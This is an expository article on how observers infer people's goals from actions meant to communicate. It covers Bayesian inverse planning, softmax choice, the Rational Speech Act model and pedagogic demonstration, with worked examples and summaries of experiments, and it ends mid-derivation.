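# Inferring people's intentions from actions that may be meant to communicate

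## What an observer can learn when an action is meant to be understood

Inferring a person's intentions means working out what they want or know from what they do. The task changes when the person knows that somebody is watching and cares what the observer concludes. For example, when an adult quickly ties a shoe on the way out of the door, a child looking on learns that the adult wanted the shoe tied, but little about how to tie the knot. An adult who is showing the child how to do it slows down, exaggerates and repeats the movements, and pauses at some of them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Communication in Action* that these oddities are clues to which steps are essential and which are incidental. The clues work only if the child realises they are deliberate, since otherwise the child could just as well put the slowness down to stiff fingers.

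The child's ability to understand the adult's actions is an example of theory of mind, which means explaining and predicting behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states to people. A goal is the outcome a person is trying to bring about. Formal models often represent it as a reward function, a rule that scores every outcome. The observer cannot see the goal and has to infer it.

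A person chooses an instrumental action only for its effect on the physical world, and a communicative action at least partly for what an observer will infer from it. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating through Acting*, give kicking a ball as an instrumental action and waving at a friend as a communicative one. One movement can serve both purposes, and the adult in the shoe lesson usually wants the shoe tied as well. *Space-time mapping relationships in sensorimotor communication during asymmetric joint action* gives the example of an athlete who may exaggerate a kick so that a teammate can tell where the play is going. It also mentions movements that athletes make to mislead opponents, which are communicative in this sense even though they are not honest.

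Viewers apparently have to recognise an action, such as drinking from a mug, before they can take it as a message about that action. Gong and colleagues made one-second videos of an actress performing the same movement with the object in her hand, with the object untouched on the table, or with no object at all. Thirty students rated how communicative each video was on a scale from 1 to 7. The untouched object got the highest average, 5.29, compared with 4.23 for the object in her hand and 3.87 for no object. If an action simply looked more communicative the less practical sense it made, the videos with no object would have had the highest average.

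### Bayes' rule and the softmax rule

The models in this field start from Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a belief in the light of evidence. Before seeing anything, the observer has some idea of how probable each goal is (the prior). For each goal, the observer then asks how likely a person with that goal would have been to act as this person did (the likelihood). Multiplying the two gives every goal a score, and dividing each score by the total turns the scores into probabilities:

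$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Here *a* is the action, *g* is the goal in question, and the sum runs over all the goals under consideration.

The same rule applies to other hidden facts, and *Learning from others* (Shafto, Goodman and Frank, 2012) gives an example that shows how much the result depends on the likelihood. A box has two buttons, A and B, and a light. Bob presses both buttons and the light comes on. The light might need only A, only B, or both, and the observer starts with no preference among these explanations. If Bob presses buttons at random, he is equally likely to press both however the box works, so each explanation gets 1/3. If Bob instead knows how the box works and wants the light on, the likelihoods differ. When the light needs both buttons, he has to press both, so the likelihood is 1. When A alone is enough, he could press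 A or press both, so the likelihood of pressing both is 1/2, and the same goes for B. The scores are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so the probability that the light needs both buttons rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though the observer saw the same events and changed only the assumption about how Bob chooses.

An observer therefore needs a theory of how people choose. The usual one is the softmax choice rule, or Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

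$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a,g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a',g)}}$$

*Q(a,g)* stands for how good action *a* is for someone with goal *g*. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, choice is completely random when β is zero and becomes optimal as β goes to infinity. If one action is one unit better than another, the person favours it by about 2.7 to 1 when β is 1 and about 20 to 1 when β is 3.

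β also fixes how much the observer learns. At zero, actions carry no information about goals and the observer is left with the prior. At a high value a single action can nearly settle the matter, which is risky if the person is in fact careless. Still, some room for error is the main attraction of the rule. An observer who assumed perfect choice would have to abandon the true goal for good after one slip.

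The curve must be exponential if the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, and better actions are more probable. With three actions, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third equals the ratio of the first to the third. Adding differences in value must therefore multiply the ratios, and exponentials are the only increasing functions that do that. This argument goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959, and *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives a modern version.

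The softmax rule's weakness is its assumption that the comparison between two options doesn't depend on what other options are available. Pitis notes that this assumption is compelling for independent actions but fails for similar ones. For example, someone who can walk round a tree on either side, and has no preference, goes left half the time. If the modeller counts two nearly identical paths on the left, the softmax rule predicts that the same person will go left two-thirds of the time.

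### Grice on meaning

The idea that actions meant for an audience carry something extra comes from the philosophy of language. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished spots that mean measles from three rings on a bus bell that mean the bus is full. Spots can mean measles only if the patient has measles, but the rings can mean the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken, because somebody meant something by them. Grice asked what a person must intend in order to mean something in this way.

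Intending to produce a belief is not enough for someone to mean something by an action. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder wants the detective to believe something, but we wouldn't say that he meant it by the handkerchief. Wanting the audience to recognize the intention is not enough either. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, wants her to believe that John is dead, and presumably wants her to know that he wants this. But seeing the head is enough to convince her, whatever Herod intends. Grice identifies what is missing by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A man who sees a photograph of his wife being too familiar with a neighbour will suspect her even if somebody left it in his room by accident. If he sees a drawing of the same scene, whether he suspects her depends on whether he thinks the artist is informing him or just doodling.

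On Grice's account, a person means something by an act when they intend it to have some effect on an audience, and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help bring the effect about. A policeman who waves a car down needs the driver to recognize that he wants the car to stop, whereas one who stands in its way can stop it without that recognition.

The shoe lesson falls between the photograph and the drawing. The child could learn part of the knot by watching the lace, whatever the adult had in mind, but can learn from the emphasis on certain steps only by recognizing it as emphasis. The definition of communicative action above is looser than Grice's because it requires only that the person act with an observer's conclusions in mind, so it would include planting the handkerchief.

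Grice later explained how hearers get from what a speaker said to what the speaker meant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes his account, conversation is to some degree cooperative, and under his maxims, speakers should be truthful, relevant, clear, and as informative as the situation requires but no more. A hearer can therefore ask why a cooperative speaker would have chosen these words over others. Ho and colleagues use the example of a friend who says they ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator. This would be true even if the friend had eaten all of it, but the listener concludes that some is left because a friend who had finished the pizza would have said so.

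### The Rational Speech Act model

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced the first Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, a Bayesian model in which a listener reasons about a speaker who reasons about a simpler listener. The model can be used to calculate how much a listener should infer from what the speaker could have said but didn't. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) includes a small example game with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of these objects in mind and may say a single word, "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Before hearing the word, the listener considers all three objects equally likely.

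The simpler listener, called the literal listener, takes words at face value. "Blue" is true of two objects, so the listener assigns each a probability of 1/2, and "square" is handled the same way because there are two squares. "Circle" and "green" are each true of only one object, so the listener identifies it with certainty.

The speaker chooses words with this literal listener in mind. A word's value to the speaker is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener will give to the right object, minus any effort of saying the word. The speaker then chooses among words by the softmax rule (this literature writes α for β). When α is 1 and all words take equal effort, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the speaker uses each word in proportion to the probability that the listener will give to the right object. For the blue circle, that probability is 1/2 after "blue" and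 1 after "circle", so the speaker says "blue" 1/3 of the time and "circle" 2/3. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, so the speaker says each 1/2 of the time.

| Object the speaker has in mind | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this table when it hears "blue". The first column gives likelihoods of 1/2 for the blue square and 1/3 for the blue circle. With equal priors, the probability of the blue square is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, and that of the blue circle is 0.4. "Blue" is equally true of both objects, so the shift from 0.5 to 0.6 comes entirely from a word the speaker could have used but didn't.

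The shift is modest because this speaker is rather unreliable. The blue square's probability rises to about 0.71 with α at 2 and about 0.89 with α at 4. The prior can also override the shift. Hearing "blue" cuts the circle's odds against the blue square by a third, so a listener who already thought the circle more than one and a half times as likely as the blue square would still favor the circle.

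Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people online, who each saw three objects and divided a bet of 100 among the options. One group bet on which word a speaker would use. Another heard a word and bet on which object the speaker meant. A third group was told only that the speaker had used a word they did not know. Their bets showed which objects stood out regardless of the word, so those bets served as the prior. The model used the speaker rule just described, with α set to 1, which Frank and Goodman derive in *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*.

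Average bets matched the model's predictions with a correlation of 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. Some of this agreement comes from easy cases, where a word is true of only one object. When Frank and Goodman removed the cases where the model predicts 0 or 100, the listeners' correlation fell to 0.87. That is still a close fit, and the third group's bets alone correlated only weakly with the listeners' (0.19), so reasoning about the speaker's choice of word must explain much of the fit. But these are averages over many people, so they don't show whether any individual goes through the steps.

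### From words to actions

The same reasoning works without words, as when Bob uses his box to teach. Suppose that A alone turns on the light. If Bob pressed A, a learner would be certain of this, but if he pressed both buttons, the learner would give that possibility a probability of only 1/3. If Bob chooses in proportion to these probabilities, he presses both only 1/4 of the time. If the light needs both buttons, he has to press both. A learner who knows that Bob is teaching and sees him press both therefore gives a probability of 2/3 to the light needing both, up from 1/2 when Bob merely wanted the light on.

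In *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, Bohn and Frank (2025) found that adults draw such conclusions from looks and gestures. A cartoon animal stood between two tables. One held a single toy, and the other held an identical toy and a different one. The animal turned to the table with two toys, and participants had to pick the toy it wanted. If it had wanted the toy that was on both tables, it could have made this clear by turning to the other table, so the different toy is the better guess. Participants chose it 81% of the time when the animal only looked, 77% when it pointed, and 80% when it looked and asked for the toy by a made-up name.

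In a later experiment, the figure fell from 67% to 51%, which is chance, when a barrier hid the single toy from the animal. Participants evidently kept track of which alternatives the animal knew about. They were also less likely to draw the inference when the animal moved unintentionally.

People can also communicate through where they place objects. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) had people place identical-looking keys on trays in a small maze, so that a later player could guess which key opened which door. A model based only on convenience correlated weakly with where people put the keys (0.32), while a model that also included what the player would infer correlated strongly (0.95). For the players' guesses the gap was much smaller, 0.91 against 0.95, because a key usually lay near its door and distance alone gave the answer. The models differed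 more clearly when a key was equally far from two doors. In one such layout, the key lay in a central tray and players leaned towards the second door. As in the blue square example, this choice makes sense given the alternatives, since a helpful designer with a key to the first door would have used a tray further left.

Actions that unfold over many steps are harder to model than a single word or a single key, and the modeller has to take the tasks in order. The first task is to model ordinary action, because a person who shows something relies on the watcher's ability to make sense of ordinary behaviour. The usual approach is inverse planning, which infers what goals would have made the actions a sensible plan. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) describes it as a standard cognitive model of theory of mind. A model of showing builds on this by adding a person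 who chooses actions for what such a watcher will conclude. People seldom announce that they are showing something, so the observer also needs a way to detect it. The modeller then has to check all of this against what people really do before using it in a machine that helps someone whose goal it does not know. The machine also needs some protection against having the wrong theory of that person, since one press of two buttons supported three different conclusions depending only on the theory of Bob.

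## Inferring a goal from ordinary action

A woman leaves her office, and a colleague watching from a window knows that she is heading for either the café or the library. She doesn't know anyone is watching, so her route depends only on where she wants to go. Someone who acts without regard to being watched is a literal actor, and an observer who assumes this is a literal observer. The colleague can infer her goal by comparing her actual walk with how she would walk to the café and how she would walk to the library. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, called this inverse planning, by analogy with the idea that vision is inverse graphics because it works back from an image to the scene behind it.

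### Building a literal observer

The observer starts with a list of goals the person might have and a prior probability for each. Here the list has two goals, and a colleague with no other information gives each a probability of 1/2.

The observer then plans for each goal in turn, which requires a description of the person's situation. The standard description is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions possible in each state, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward or penalty for each action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so a planner can ignore how the person got there. For the woman's walk, the state is her position, an action is a step in some direction, and every step carries a penalty of 1 until she arrives.

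From this description the observer can calculate the value *V* of every position for each goal, which is minus the total cost she can expect to pay from there on. A common method, value iteration, starts with a guess for every position and recalculates each one from its neighbours, over and over, until the numbers stop changing. The action value *Q* is the value she can expect after taking a particular action, minus the cost of the action itself:

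$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_g(s') - C(a)$$

Here *s* is the present state, *s'* is a possible next state, and *C(a)* is the cost of the action. The softmax rule turns these values into the probability of each action for a person with goal *g*. A walk consists of many steps, so the observer multiplies the prior by the probability of every step:

$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_T) \propto P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s_t,a_t)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s_t,a')}}$$

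The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total again gives the final probabilities.

Suppose the woman reaches a junction. Turning left leaves her 4 steps from the café and 6 from the library, and turning right reverses these distances. With β at 0.5, she turns left with probability 0.73 if she wants the café and 0.27 if she wants the library. If the colleague starts at 50/50, one left turn raises the probability of the café to 0.73. If her next step is equally informative and also favours the café, the probabilities of the café and the library become proportional to 0.73² and 0.27², and the café's rises to 0.88. An equally informative step towards the library would instead bring the colleague back to 50/50. With β at 2, the first left turn alone raises the probability of the café to 0.98, because someone that reliable would hardly ever take the longer way.

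Planning lets the observer interpret behaviour in places where nobody has walked before. If builders close the right-hand path, everyone has to turn left, so the observer can no longer infer a person's goal from the turn. An observer who plans can work this out from the layout. Baker and colleagues contrasted this with methods that learn from experience which actions go with which goals, since those methods need new data when the surroundings change.

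### Tests in simple mazes

In the 2005 study, sixteen people watched animations of a mouse running to a piece of cheese from different starting points. In one condition, the mouse always took a fairly direct path. In the other, it ran to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box and then to the cheese. The first run was the same in both conditions because the direct path passed through the spot. After each run, viewers rated whether the mouse would go straight to the cheese or through the spot from a new starting point.

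Viewers who saw direct runs kept expecting a direct path, while those who saw runs with a detour began with the same expectation but grew more confident of the detour with each run. The model shows the same shift because its prior favours simple goals, but repeated detours are more probable if the mouse wants to pass through the spot. The test was modest, since the model had only eight average ratings to match and two numbers were fitted to put its predictions on the rating scale.

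*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reports a much larger study. Participants watched a dot, described as an alien, move through a maze with a wall in it. In one experiment, when the animation paused, they rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In another, they saw a longer path and rated how likely each goal was at an earlier point. In a third, they saw complete paths and predicted the dot's route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between people's ratings and four sets of predictions, which differ in what they assume about goals.

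| Assumption about the goal | Current goal (16 people) | Earlier goal, in hindsight (16 people) | Future route (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal may include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Goal is whatever the last move pointed to | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last row is a simple motion cue that ignores the dot's earlier path. For the current goal it does almost as well as the best planning model, because the two give the same answer in most of the animations. They differ when the wall has a gap in it. A dot heading for goal B, in the lower right corner, would have gone through the gap. When the dot went round the wall instead, viewers rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the dot's latest moves pointed equally towards both. The motion cue gives A and B about the same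 rating. Viewers must have compared the dot's path with the shortcut it didn't take, as inverse planning requires.

No single assumption about goals fits all three experiments, but in each one, the assumption that best matched people's ratings also made the dots' movements most probable. Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer the kind of goal as well as the specific goal. The experiments don't test this directly, because both the task and the paths differed between them.

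### When the person may be mistaken

The dots in these mazes could see everything. Real people can be wrong about where things are, so a detour may show ignorance rather than preference. Suppose that one café-goer in five wrongly thinks the café is on the right of the junction, while everyone going to the library knows the way. With β at 0.5, a right turn now leaves the café with a probability of 0.33, compared with 0.27 if everybody knew the way. To allow for such mistakes, the observer considers every combination of a goal *g* and a belief *b*:

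$$P(g,b \mid a) \propto P(a \mid g,b)\,P(g,b)$$

The planning model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the person sees only part of the state, assigns probabilities to the rest, and updates those probabilities after seeing more.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested this extension with stories about food trucks. In one, a student leaves his office and sees a Korean truck nearby, but a building hides the other parking spot. He walks round the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. A model that uses only the places he reached could not produce this answer, because the Mexican truck was at none of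 them.

Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. The full model's correlation with their average ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For desires, the correlation was only 0.72 in a version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were, and 0.75 in a version that ignored the effort of walking. Neither version could predict the belief ratings. The first was bound to fail because it assumed the student was never wrong or unsure about the trucks.

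A model based on motion cues was a stronger alternative, doing worse than the full model on desires (0.62) but matching it on beliefs (0.77). Its ten weights were fitted to the ratings, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters, so it missed finer differences. Even so, the belief ratings in this experiment don't by themselves establish that people reason through a plan. The analysis also left out five scenarios in which the student's behaviour made no sense for a rational person, so it provides little evidence about how people interpret such behaviour.

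A second experiment distinguished the explanations more clearly. In it, 176 people inferred where three food carts stood from the path of a walker who could see them. The walker liked cart A best, then B, then C, but A and B might be closed. In one scenario, the walker saw the north spot, went far enough to see the west spot, and then returned north to eat. Most participants put B in the north and A in the west, which makes sense if the walker went looking for A and found it closed. Over 19 scenarios, the full model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for motion cues, even though the cues now had 48 fitted weights.

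People also seem to judge when such inferences are worth making. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) recruited 222 people for a treasure hunt in which they could pay a small cost to watch another player who knew where a useful amulet was. In one layout, participants watched for 2.9 steps on average, about as long as it took the other player to make a revealing turn. When there were two more places the amulet could be, the average rose to 7 steps. A model that weighed the expected information against the cost of watching predicted the number of steps well, with a correlation of 0.83. People watched slightly longer than the model predicted, perhaps in case the other player's last move was a mistake.

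### Separating costs from rewards

Watching where someone goes reveals which goal they chose. It may also reveal how much they wanted it. If a person climbs a hill to reach one shop but won't climb the same hill to reach another, they presumably value the first shop more. The underlying assumption is that people choose actions with high utility, where utility is the reward of the outcome minus the cost of getting there:

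$$U = R - C$$

Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* that this assumption organises how people understand themselves and others from a young age. An action depends on the difference between its reward and its cost, so a refusal can have two explanations. Someone who won't climb the stairs for cake may dislike cake or may have a bad knee. If they won't climb the stairs even for their favourite things, the bad knee is the better explanation. Another paper, also called *The naïve utility calculus*, found that a model that infers costs and rewards together fits people's judgements better than one that infers only the goal.

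Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested 80 infants for this reasoning in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*. In the first of three experiments, 24 infants watched an animated character with two others it could try to reach. To reach one, it jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one; to reach the other, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. If the three barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, reaching the first target is worth between 1 and 2 units to the character, and reaching the second is worth between 2 and 3. The infants then saw the character choose between the two targets with no barriers in the way. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so they should look longer if the character chooses the target it values less.

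The infants looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when the character chose the target it had done less to reach, and 21.8 seconds when it chose the other. They could have been responding to the height, distance or speed of the jumps rather than to effort. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness for another 24 infants, and with gaps of different width for the remaining 32. Both groups also looked longer when the character chose the target it had done less to reach, for 30.9 seconds against 27.1 with ramps and 23.1 against 17.5 with gaps.

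The effects were moderate and individual infants varied a great deal, so the pattern across three kinds of obstacle is better evidence than any one experiment. It shows that infants can rank two rewards by the effort spent on them, but not whether they think of that effort as exertion, physical force, or both.

### What the modeller has to decide

An observer can only infer goals that the modeller has listed. Suppose the woman at the junction might also be going to a park that is equally far either way. With equal priors on the three goals and β at 0.5, a left turn gives the café a probability of 0.49 instead of 0.73. If the modeller forgets the park, its share of the probability goes to the café and the library, and the observer becomes too confident. Language models can suggest goals that the modeller hasn't thought of.

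Adding goals without limit causes a different problem, because a long enough series of stops can explain any path perfectly. An observer could conclude that someone who wanders slightly on the way home wanted to visit every point along the way. Bayes' rule partly prevents this if complicated goals start with low priors, as they did in the mouse experiment. A small detour then looks like noise, while a large one, or the same one repeated from several starting points, suggests a real stop. Participants in the 2009 study followed this pattern when they predicted future routes.

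The right value for β is less clear. With the best assumption about goals in each case, the values that best fitted people's ratings in 2009 were 2 for current goals, 0.5 for goals in hindsight and 5 for future routes. Baker and colleagues note that they told participants in the hindsight experiment that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, which may have made the aliens seem less reliable. The paths in the experiment on future routes also contained less noise. These values describe how reliably viewers expected the dots to act, which may differ from how reliably real people act.

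β also absorbs whatever else is missing from the model. For current goals, the model with one fixed goal needed a β of 0.5, because it could explain a detour only as carelessness. The model in which goals could change fitted best at 2. The units matter too. Doubling every reward and cost while halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so modellers can't simply carry a value over from one study to another.

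A single β also treats every departure from the best path as random, but people often depart from it in their own regular ways. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, found that people quickly learn someone's movement quirks and discount them when inferring goals. In a second experiment, participants explained movements in their own words. How readily they attributed an unnecessary movement to a goal depended on how the person usually moved rather than on how direct the path was.

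Suppose the woman values keeping to the left as much as saving two steps. With β at 0.5, a left turn now raises the probability of the café only to 0.64, because she might well have turned left on the way to the library. A right turn becomes more informative and raises the probability of the library to 0.81. An observer would have to see her in other places to learn this preference, because at this junction alone, a habit of keeping left is hard to tell from a fondness for the café.

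### Relationships as part of the situation

The costs in these examples are all physical. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to social goals, such as helping or hindering someone who is trying to get up a hill. In September 2026, *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* added a social cost to the planning model. If two people bite from the same burrito, an observer who considers only food and effort concludes that they were hungry, but most people would also conclude that they know each other well.

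The model treats two people acting together as a single planner and subtracts discomfort from their utility along with effort. Discomfort depends on how much the action *a* exposes them to each other and on the intimacy *I* of their relationship, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{discomfort}(a) = \text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

The number γ sets how much intimacy reduces discomfort. If γ is 1, a couple with an intimacy of 0.9 feel a tenth of the discomfort that complete strangers would.

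Six preregistered experiments tested the model on 1,554 people in the United States. Participants read short stories about two characters and rated what they believed before and after learning what the characters did. A language model supplied the actions the characters could have taken instead and scored each action for reward, effort and risk. Sharing food was stronger evidence that the characters wanted it if their relationship was formal, and refusing to share was stronger evidence that they didn't want it if they were close. When participants had to infer the relationship, biting from the same burrito suggested intimacy, but less so if the characters were very hungry or the nearest knife was far away.

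The model's correlation with the average changes in belief was about 0.99 in all three groups of experiments. Its advantage over the two comparison models was partly guaranteed, because one left out relationships and the other left out rewards and effort. The effect of the missing knife is more informative, because the model without effort predicted greater intimacy after a shared bite but couldn't predict that the distance to the knife would matter. After examining the model's errors, the researchers also adjusted how it weighs alternative actions, so the reported fit isn't purely a test of advance predictions.

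The strongest result is that weights fitted to the food stories also predicted judgements about sharing beds, secrets and towels, with a correlation of 0.98. Treating the pair as one planner leaves out cases where one person is reluctant, and which acts count as intimate varies between cultures.

### When an action fits two goals equally well

Before the junction, every step the woman takes brings her one step closer to both the café and the library. Each step is equally probable under either goal, whatever the value of β, so it multiplies both scores by the same number, which cancels out when the colleague divides by the total. After twenty such steps, the colleague is still at 50/50. Viewers of the 2009 mazes responded in much the same way. While the dot followed a path that was close to the shortest route to both A and B, they gave the two goals similar ratings, and they settled on one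 only after the dot had passed the wall and turned.

A robot that has to start helping before the paths divide can't wait for the woman to turn, as someone watching from a window can. She could make her goal clear early, with almost no extra effort, by drifting towards the left side of the path. As a literal actor, she has no reason to do so. As long as her steps serve both goals equally well, the literal observer learns nothing about which one she has.

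## Modelling a person who acts in order to be understood

Suppose the woman looks up, sees her colleague at the window, and wants the colleague to know that she is going to the café. She can now choose her steps partly for what the colleague will infer from them. Someone who chooses actions to inform an observer is called a pedagogic actor. An observer who assumes the actor is doing this is called a pragmatic observer, and can ask why someone who wanted to be understood would have walked the way she did.

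Modellers build the pedagogic actor and the pragmatic observer in the same order as the speaker and the pragmatic listener in the RSA model. The actor plans around a literal observer, and the pragmatic observer works backwards from the actor's choices. But the RSA model starts from the meanings of words, and an action such as walking on the left side of a path has no conventional meaning.

### Where an action gets its meaning

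Ho and colleagues use inverse planning, rather than a dictionary, to give actions their basic meaning. An action means whatever a literal observer would infer from it. Walking on the left suggests the café only because people who want the café have more reason to walk on that side.

An action's meaning therefore depends on the surroundings much more than a word's literal meaning does, so the woman would need a different signal if builders closed the right-hand path. But people can use signals that nobody has agreed on beforehand. Ho and colleagues give the example of a cyclist who takes her hands off the handlebars while a friend rides beside her. The movement has no fixed meaning, but the friend can see that she stays upright and conclude that she doesn't need her hands to balance.

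Both people need roughly the same idea of what makes sense as ordinary behaviour. If the colleague doesn't know that the café is on the left, it won't help the woman to drift that way.

### Planning for what the observer will conclude

Ho and colleagues start from the planner of the previous section, which they call instrumental planning, and add a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

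$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Big[R_g(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_g(s',a')\Big]$$

*R* is the reward for the step under goal *g*, with any cost already subtracted.

In belief-directed planning, the person also keeps track of what a literal observer believes, and gets an extra reward when that belief moves towards the truth:

$$Q_g(s,b,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Big[R_g(s,a,s') + \kappa\big(b'(g)-b(g)\big) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_g(s',b',a')\Big]$$

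Here *b(g)* is the probability that the literal observer gives to the true goal before the step, and *b'(g)* is the probability after it. The weight κ sets how much informing the observer matters compared with everything else. At zero, the formula reduces to instrumental planning. The softmax rule turns the values into probabilities of actions, and the pragmatic observer puts those probabilities into Bayes' rule:

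$$P(g \mid s,b,a) \propto P_{\text{pedagogic}}(a \mid s,b,g)\,P(g)$$

Suppose that drifting to the left side of the path, instead of keeping to the middle, adds half a step to the woman's walk if she wants the café and a step and a half if she wants the library. With β at 0.5, a literal observer expects 44% of café-goers and 32% of library-goers to drift left. If her colleague starts at 50/50, the colleague's probability for the café rises to 0.58 if the woman drifts left and falls to 0.45 if she keeps to the middle, a difference of about 0.12. If the woman counts only what the colleague concludes before the junction, drifting is worth the extra half step once κ is above about 4.

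With κ at 10, she drifts left 59% of the time if she wants the café but only 20% of the time if she wants the library, because drifting left would then mislead her colleague as well as lengthen her walk. A pragmatic observer who sees her drift left therefore gives the café a probability of 0.75, compared with the literal observer's 0.58. The pragmatic observer learns more from the same step because a person who wants to be understood has an extra reason to take it when it indicates her real goal and to avoid it when it would mislead.

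In one set of simulations, Ho and colleagues set κ to 10 in a game where stepping on a bad tile lost 2 points, so raising the observer's belief in the truth by 0.2 made up for stepping on one bad tile. No value of κ is correct in general, since it describes how much a particular person cares about informing a particular observer. The extra reward can also be for something other than conveying the truth. Someone who wants to hide her goal, for example, would get a reward when the observer's belief in it falls.

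The discount gives the woman a reason to make her goal clear sooner. If her colleague's belief that her goal is the café goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.9, the gains are 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to the last belief minus the first. Without a discount, only this total would matter, so a woman who was sure to convince her colleague in the end would gain nothing by doing it early.

Tracking the observer's beliefs also helps explain repetition. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) note in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* that people demonstrating a task sometimes go back over the same spots. In a planner that tracks only position, returning to a spot gains nothing. If the planner also tracks the observer's belief, the second visit leaves the observer more certain than the first did, and the person can move on once the observer is convinced.

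Planning is harder in this model because beliefs vary continuously, so they can't all be listed. Ho and colleagues calculated values for a limited set of beliefs and rounded every other belief to the nearest one. They claim only that the formulas describe the problem people are solving, not that people calculate in this way.

### The footpath example, level by level

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a simple example in which a robot watches a person cross a park. Walking on the pavement is always allowed, and the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that walking on the grass is allowed too. The two routes are equally good, so a literal actor who is allowed on the grass picks each surface half the time, while one who isn't keeps to the pavement.

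The robot sees the person on the pavement. If it is a literal observer, the likelihood of this is 1/2 if the grass is open and 1 if it is off limits. With equal priors, the probability that the grass is open is

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If the person had walked on the grass, the robot would have been certain that it was open.

A pedagogic actor considers what the literal observer will conclude from her choice. Under the proportional rule, she picks each surface in proportion to the probability that the observer would then give to the truth. If the grass is open, that probability is 1/3 after pavement and 1 after grass, so she keeps to the pavement with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4. If the grass is off limits, she still always keeps to the pavement, because walking on the grass would convince the observer that it is open.

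A pragmatic observer who sees pavement uses 1/4 in place of 1/2:

$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1} = \frac{1}{5}$$

The same two steps can be repeated at another level. When the grass is open, an actor who plans around this pragmatic observer compares 1/5 with 1, so she keeps to the pavement with probability (1/5) / (1/5 + 1) = 1/6. If an observer expects this and sees her on the pavement, the probability he gives to the grass being open is (1/6) / (1/6 + 1) = 1/7.

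| Pair of actor and observer | Chance that the actor takes the pavement when the grass is open | Observer's belief that the grass is open, after seeing pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Literal actor and literal observer | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Pedagogic actor and pragmatic observer | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| One level further | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| Two levels further | 1/8 | 1/9 |

The denominator in the last column goes up by 2 each time. At every level, walking on the grass proves that the grass is open, so the extra reasoning changes only what the observer infers when the person takes the pavement. Each observer draws a stronger conclusion than the one before from the fact that the person didn't use the clearer signal, much as the RSA listener did on hearing "blue" instead of "circle".

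### When teacher and learner expect each other

The levels could go on for ever, which raises the question of where they lead. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, answer this for a teacher who picks examples *d* to convey a concept *h*. They write two equations, one for each person:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

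$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

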